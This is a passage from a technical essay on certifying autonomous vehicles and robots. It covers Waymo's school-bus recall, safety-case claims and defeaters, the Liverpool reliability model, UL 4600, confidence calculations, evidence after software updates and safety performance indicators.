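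Another concern is that a fleet may keep repeating a foreseeable fault. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, since children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told the district it had updated its software. In December, the company recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

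Waymo knew of no injuries from these incidents, so they added nothing to its crash rate. The company pointed out that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers, but it still recalled the software. Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it and offer a free repair, even if the vehicles have a good record in other situations.

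Recall law contradicts the use of a single average, but it does consider frequency and severity in deciding what counts as a defect. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court required more than a trivial number of failures. It said that whether a part is defective depends partly on how often it fails and how important it is to safe driving.

A supporter of premise 3 can reply that certifiers should set separate thresholds for different situations and groups of people. For school buses, they could count every illegal pass as a failure, whether or not it hurts anyone, and allow at most 1 per 1,000 encounters. About 3,000 test-track encounters without an illegal pass would show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this threshold, if the encounters resembled real ones. This threshold would have drawn attention to Waymo's fault before any child was hurt.

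The certifier would also have to decide whether human behaviour is an adequate standard in each situation. American school transport officials estimate that drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Parents could find a self-driving car unacceptable even if it did this only as often as human drivers do.

Separate thresholds are much harder to test when the outcome is rare. If child pedestrians made up 2% of road deaths (an illustrative share), showing that a fleet kills them no more often than human drivers do would take about 14 billion miles, 50 times as many as for all deaths. Certifiers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as track tests with child-sized dummies and the rate of near misses. They also can't set a threshold for a situation that nobody has thought of. O'Kelly and colleagues raised a similar difficulty about definitions of correct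 driving that need ever more exceptions.

Even a complete set of thresholds would not determine what a manufacturer must do about a known fault. Suppose a fleet causes 3 deaths per billion miles, below its threshold of 3.3, and engineers discover that a software error accounts for 0.1 of the 3. The fleet still meets its threshold, so the threshold gives the manufacturer no reason to fix the error. But the manufacturer now knows how to prevent the next death from it. ALARP requires the repair if the update costs little, and recall law may require it too. A certifier who sets thresholds therefore also needs a rule that requires the manufacturer to keep looking for faults after deployment and fix them.

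## The estimate inside a safety case

A certifier who receives a failure probability below the threshold still has to decide whether to believe it. The figure could be wrong because the engineers counted the wrong events, simulated the wrong traffic or changed the software after the tests. A safety case sets out the reasons for believing the figure, the objections the engineers considered and their answers to those objections.

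### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car collides in fewer than one in a million braking events". An argument explains why several smaller claims, if true, establish a larger one. Evidence, such as test results, proofs or measurements, supports the smallest claims. The step from small claims to a large one often needs its own justification. For example, if engineers replace "the car is acceptably safe" with "the car meets requirements 1 to 40", they have to argue that a car that meets all forty is acceptably safe.

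A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the grounds for believing it. Twenty collisions in a million representative runs would rebut the claim about braking events. Finding that the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones would undercut it. The true collision rate might still be low enough, but the simulation would no longer be a good reason to think so.

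*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) collects defeaters from ten papers and sorts them into seven categories, including logical fallacies, problems in the operating environment and weak evidence. In one example, an uncalibrated battery monitor undermines the claim that a drone has enough charge for its flight. The paper's example of the gambler's fallacy is the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. If future flights resemble those 100, the record supports only a weaker claim, that the probability of failure per flight is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

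Engineers have to look for defeaters deliberately, because people who have built a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, raise this concern about cases that contain only positive arguments. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that car makers often write the safety argument last, from documents they already have. The argument then tends to follow the available evidence. Engineers who draft it at the start of development find out which evidence is missing while they can still collect it.

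### A case for one learned controller

Suppose a car with a learned controller and a camera follows other vehicles at a distance of 30 m on dry motorways. The top claim is that it collides in fewer than 1 in a million braking events in this domain, with 95% confidence. The figures are again illustrative.

| Sub-claim | A defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: the tests count every collision that matters | The log records only crashes in which an airbag deploys, so it omits a motorcyclist knocked over at low speed | A comparison of the log with video, police reports and insurance claims |
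| Operational distribution: the simulated traffic matches these roads | The recordings contain almost no pile-ups, in which the leader stops nearly at once | Crash statistics for sudden stops, and a bound that also holds for harsher traffic |
| Estimator: the bound on the simulated failure probability is wrong at most 5% of the time | The importance sampler hardly ever combined low sun with ordinary braking | Enough ordinary runs for a valid finite-sample bound, or a separate study of glare |
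| Simulator: the real car fails no more often than the simulated one, apart from a stated allowance | The simulated brakes are 2% too strong | Brake measurements on a track, and a new calculation with the weakest brakes found |
| Validity after deployment: the car on the road is still the car that the engineers tested, in the same conditions | An update has changed the detector | A record of changes, repeated tests and monitoring in use |

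The 95% in the top claim comes from the estimator alone. The other four sub-claims have no known error rate, so 95% confidence in the top claim is justified only if the certifier accepts them without serious doubt. One defeater can also affect several rows. With glare, for example, engineers need to know how often it occurs, whether the sampler produced it and whether the simulator can render it.

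Engineers add allowances to the simulation's bound for known differences between the simulation and real driving. Suppose the bound is 4 in 10 million, and they add 3 in 10 million for differences in the brakes and 1 in 10 million for occasions when the car strays onto a wet road. The total of 8 in 10 million meets the threshold. If a reviewer then shows that the car strays onto wet roads three times as often as assumed, the total rises to 10 in 10 million and the claim fails. A complete case must also add the risks from cut-ins, junctions and every other hazard. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, strongly recommends such a sum.

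### The Liverpool reliability model

For the learned component of such a case, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives in use (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*). They demonstrate the method on an artificial problem in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

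1. Split the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often an input falls into each cell, by smoothing the recorded inputs into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate each cell's error rate, by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the share that the network mislabels. A cell that contains recorded points from both classes counts as always wrong.
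4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency of use, and add the results. This is the same weighted average as for dry and wet roads, with cells in place of road conditions.

The estimated error probability is 0.49%. If all cells were equally common, it would be 0.30%. The estimate is higher because the network makes most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

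The network's error on ordinary test data is 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. A certifier should ask why, because test data that represent actual use already provide a fair estimate of the same probability. The third step may be one reason. For cells without recorded points, Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell that the network mislabels completely is counted as correct. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong where the network performs very badly, and suggest that people could label more inputs.

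The confidence bound needs checking as well. The published upper limit, at 97.5% confidence, is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. But applying the paper's formula to the variance in the same table gives a limit of about 0.9%. Either the table lists a standard deviation as a variance or the published limit is too low.

Camera images need a different method, because even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and no computer could go through every cell of a space with that many dimensions. The researchers compress each image to a few numbers and use these to estimate how common the image is. They then test slightly altered versions of a random sample of images.

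Estimating the probability of error under small alterations can reverse a ranking based on test errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network mislabelled 8.5% of test images, and a second network, trained on deliberately altered images, mislabelled 16.3%. But the estimated error probabilities were 31.5% for the ordinary network and 9.7% for the second, because small alterations caused errors much more often in the ordinary network. The second network is the better choice only if such alterations occur in use. The method assumes that all small alterations around an image are equally likely, which may not hold for real rain or sensor noise.

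### An underwater robot and a ground robot

Dong and colleagues applied the method to two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to find and inspect objects such as pipes and gas tanks, keep a safe distance from them and return to a docking cage. The second was a real four-wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Both used the same type of detector, trained once on ordinary images and once on altered ones. The table gives average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, on test images.

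| Robot | Ordinary training | Training on altered images | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | 0.92 | 0.85 | docking cage, from 0.91 to 0.71 |
| Ground robot | 0.99 | 0.80 | one-way sign, from 0.99 to 0.52 |

Training on altered images reduced the underwater vehicle's estimated error probability, even though it also reduced precision. For the ground robot, precision fell so much that the researchers warn of a net loss of reliability. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a standard technique for making networks more robust will make a particular robot safer.

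To connect detection errors with harm, the researchers went through the data passed between the underwater vehicle's parts and asked what would happen if each item were late, missing or wrong. A wrong label, for example, can lead the vehicle to come too close to a pipe. They arranged these chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram from which engineers can calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of component failures. Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable accident rate to the error rate allowed for the detector.

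The case remained incomplete because the researchers had no acceptable accident rate to start from. They wanted to compare the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but lacked records of how often these people fail. They also deferred the claims about locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them. A certifier of the underwater vehicle would therefore have an estimated error rate for one function and no threshold to judge it against.

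### Release criteria and standards

UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety either, according to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024). It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk according to the safety case, so the manufacturer has to say what risk is acceptable and defend the choice. The standard is more specific about what the case must cover. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) states that a claim that perception works well enough needs at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but that UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to test them. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard and accept quite different risks.

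Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide whether its cars are ready for a new deployment, and it also uses them in a broader safety case. The company says no single metric or method can establish safety, so it combines quantitative and qualitative evidence (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025).

The company's earlier account, Waymo (2023), divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. A braking system without a backup would be an architectural hazard, and a tendency to pull out too early would be a behavioural one. The surge in requests for remote help during the San Francisco blackout was an in-service operational hazard. For behavioural hazards, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) organises the acceptance criteria partly by the severity of the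 possible harm and by the car's role in a conflict. Otherwise, a car that rarely causes conflicts but responds badly to those that others cause could pass on its average performance.

Twelve criteria are harder to satisfy by luck than one, but they leave more room for judgement. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates against public reports, but they would need the complete case to check the qualitative evidence. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) complain in *I came, I saw, I certified* that even researchers who propose methods for such cases often don't publish a complete one. Length may be part of the reason, since one preliminary case they mention, for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces, runs to 200 pages.

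Industrial robots usually need a simpler safety case. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for them, starts with a risk assessment of the robot and its surroundings. Where guards, force limits and an emergency stop are enough to prevent harm, the case needs a failure rate for these protections but not for the learned controller. A car on a motorway has no equivalent safe stop, so its case needs failure rates for both the protections and the controller.

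### A number for confidence, or doubts resolved one by one

A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims in the braking case may be less than 95% sure that all five are true. If the doubts are independent, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as low as 75% if no two claims are ever wrong together, and as high as 95% if they are always wrong together. To be at least 95% sure of the whole case however the doubts are related, the reviewer would have to be 99% sure of each sub-claim.

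Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a method that combines such probabilities differently depending on how independent and how diverse the sub-claims are. Obtaining the individual probabilities is harder than combining them.

Subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs, derives them from counts where it can. From r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, it calculates

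belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2),

which always add up to 1. With no observations the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a detector for traffic cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The belief is 0.956, the disbelief 0.043 and the uncertainty only 0.0008. This tiny uncertainty covers only the limited number of cones. The test images might also be unlike real roadworks, and the researchers add extra uncertainty for that by hand. Nothing in the counts determines how much to add.

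A Bayesian network has the same weakness. It is a diagram of connected claims, with a probability for each claim given the claims it depends on. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure the simulator is valid, and the top claim has a 95% probability if the simulator is valid and 50% if it isn't. The top claim's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%. The 50% is a guess, and a large network contains many such guesses. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) consider a network for an entire driving system usually infeasible. They report that industrial safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

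Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach, want reviewers to resolve doubts before calculating probabilities. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) aims for "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no unresolved doubt remains that could change the decision. Engineers search for doubts, called defeaters, and record their answer to each. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only to cases that are already logically sound, mainly for less critical systems and for judging residual doubts.

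For large doubts, this order seems right. If nobody knows whether the simulator can reproduce glare, an engineer can find out. Entering "90% sure" in a network gives the certifier no new information and may make a serious gap look like a small reduction in confidence. However, the approach gives reviewers no way to judge when they have searched long enough, and residual doubts add up. Twenty doubts that each have a 1% chance of invalidating the case could together have a 20% chance of doing so. A rough sum like this can show that too many small doubts remain, even if nobody trusts its exact value.

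### Old evidence after an update

The car described in a safety case seldom stays the same for long. Retraining can change every number in a network, so tests of the old version are not direct evidence about the new one. In the braking case, the definition of failure, the traffic recordings and the brake measurements remain useful, but the bound on the failure probability does not. Engineers can repeat a simulation study in days or weeks, but they can't repeat years of driving for each new version, so a record such as Waymo's 271 million miles covers successive software versions.

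Some of the old bound can survive if the two versions mostly behave alike. The new version can fail only in events where the old one would also have failed or where the two behave differently. So

P_new ≤ P_old + P(they differ) × P(new version fails when they differ).

Suppose the old bound is 8 in 10 million, the versions differ in 1 event in 1,000, and the new version fails in at most 1 in 10,000 of those events. The update adds at most 1 in 10 million, and the total of 9 in 10 million still meets the threshold. Showing that the new version's failure rate is this low takes about 30,000 runs without a failure in events where the versions differ. A random test of all events would need 30 million runs to set the same limit on the added risk. The old and new bounds are each wrong up to 5% of the time, so the sum has a confidence of only 90% unless the engineers raise the confidence of both.

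The saving is larger when the update affects fewer events. A corrected rule for school buses may affect very few, while a retrained detector may make the car brake slightly earlier or later in nearly all of them. If the versions differ in every event, the formula gives no saving. Manufacturers also need evidence that a correction works, since Waymo's cars passed more school buses illegally in Austin after an update. Future Transport-News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that the company applies its release method to major software upgrades as well as to new areas and vehicles. Someone must then decide which upgrades are major, and the amount of code changed is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes.

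### Indicators in use

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 requires manufacturers to monitor safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and the manufacturer has to act. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as uncertain detections, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

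Leading indicators can also work much faster. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars meets 100,000 braking events a day, and the safety case assumes that the car ahead brakes harder than 7 m/s² in 1 event out of 10,000. The fleet should then record about ten such events a day. If engineers set an alarm to go off at 20 in a day, chance alone will trigger it about once in 290 days. If hard braking becomes three times as common, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off each day.

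Collisions at the threshold rate of 1 in a million events would happen once every ten days. If that rate tripled, the fleet would have about nine collisions a month instead of three. An alarm set to go off at eight collisions a month would still miss the increase a third of the time.

Confirming the estimate takes longer than finding a wrong assumption. Showing from road data alone that the fleet fails in fewer than 1 in a million events requires 30 days without a collision. Even if the fleet's true rate is 8 in 10 million, it has only a 9% chance of going that long without one. For most fleets that narrowly meet the threshold, confirmation will take many more months.

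An assessor also has to decide how much weight to give a violation. After thousands of good observations, a few bad ones hardly change an ordinary Bayesian estimate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore use a rule that lowers confidence immediately after a violation and raises it gradually while no more occur. This suits an alarm, but the result is no longer a probability that a certifier can compare with an acceptance threshold. A manufacturer that wants both an alarm and such a probability would have to calculate them separately.

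Indicators can fail too. If the count of missed vehicles drops to zero after an update, the detector may have improved, or the software that recognises misses may have stopped working. Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators that check whether the first ones work as expected.

A pooled count can also hide which conditions the fleet has rarely driven in. The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain with high wind at night, and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 80%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The estimate for a situation with few observations stays highly uncertain, however many miles the fleet has driven in other situations. Engineers can collect such data in shadow mode, in which a new component processes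 live sensor data without controlling the car. This works well for a detector, because engineers can compare its output with what was really there. A new braking controller is harder to judge this way, because the old controller's actions determine what happens next, so engineers can't observe whether the new one would have caused or avoided a crash.
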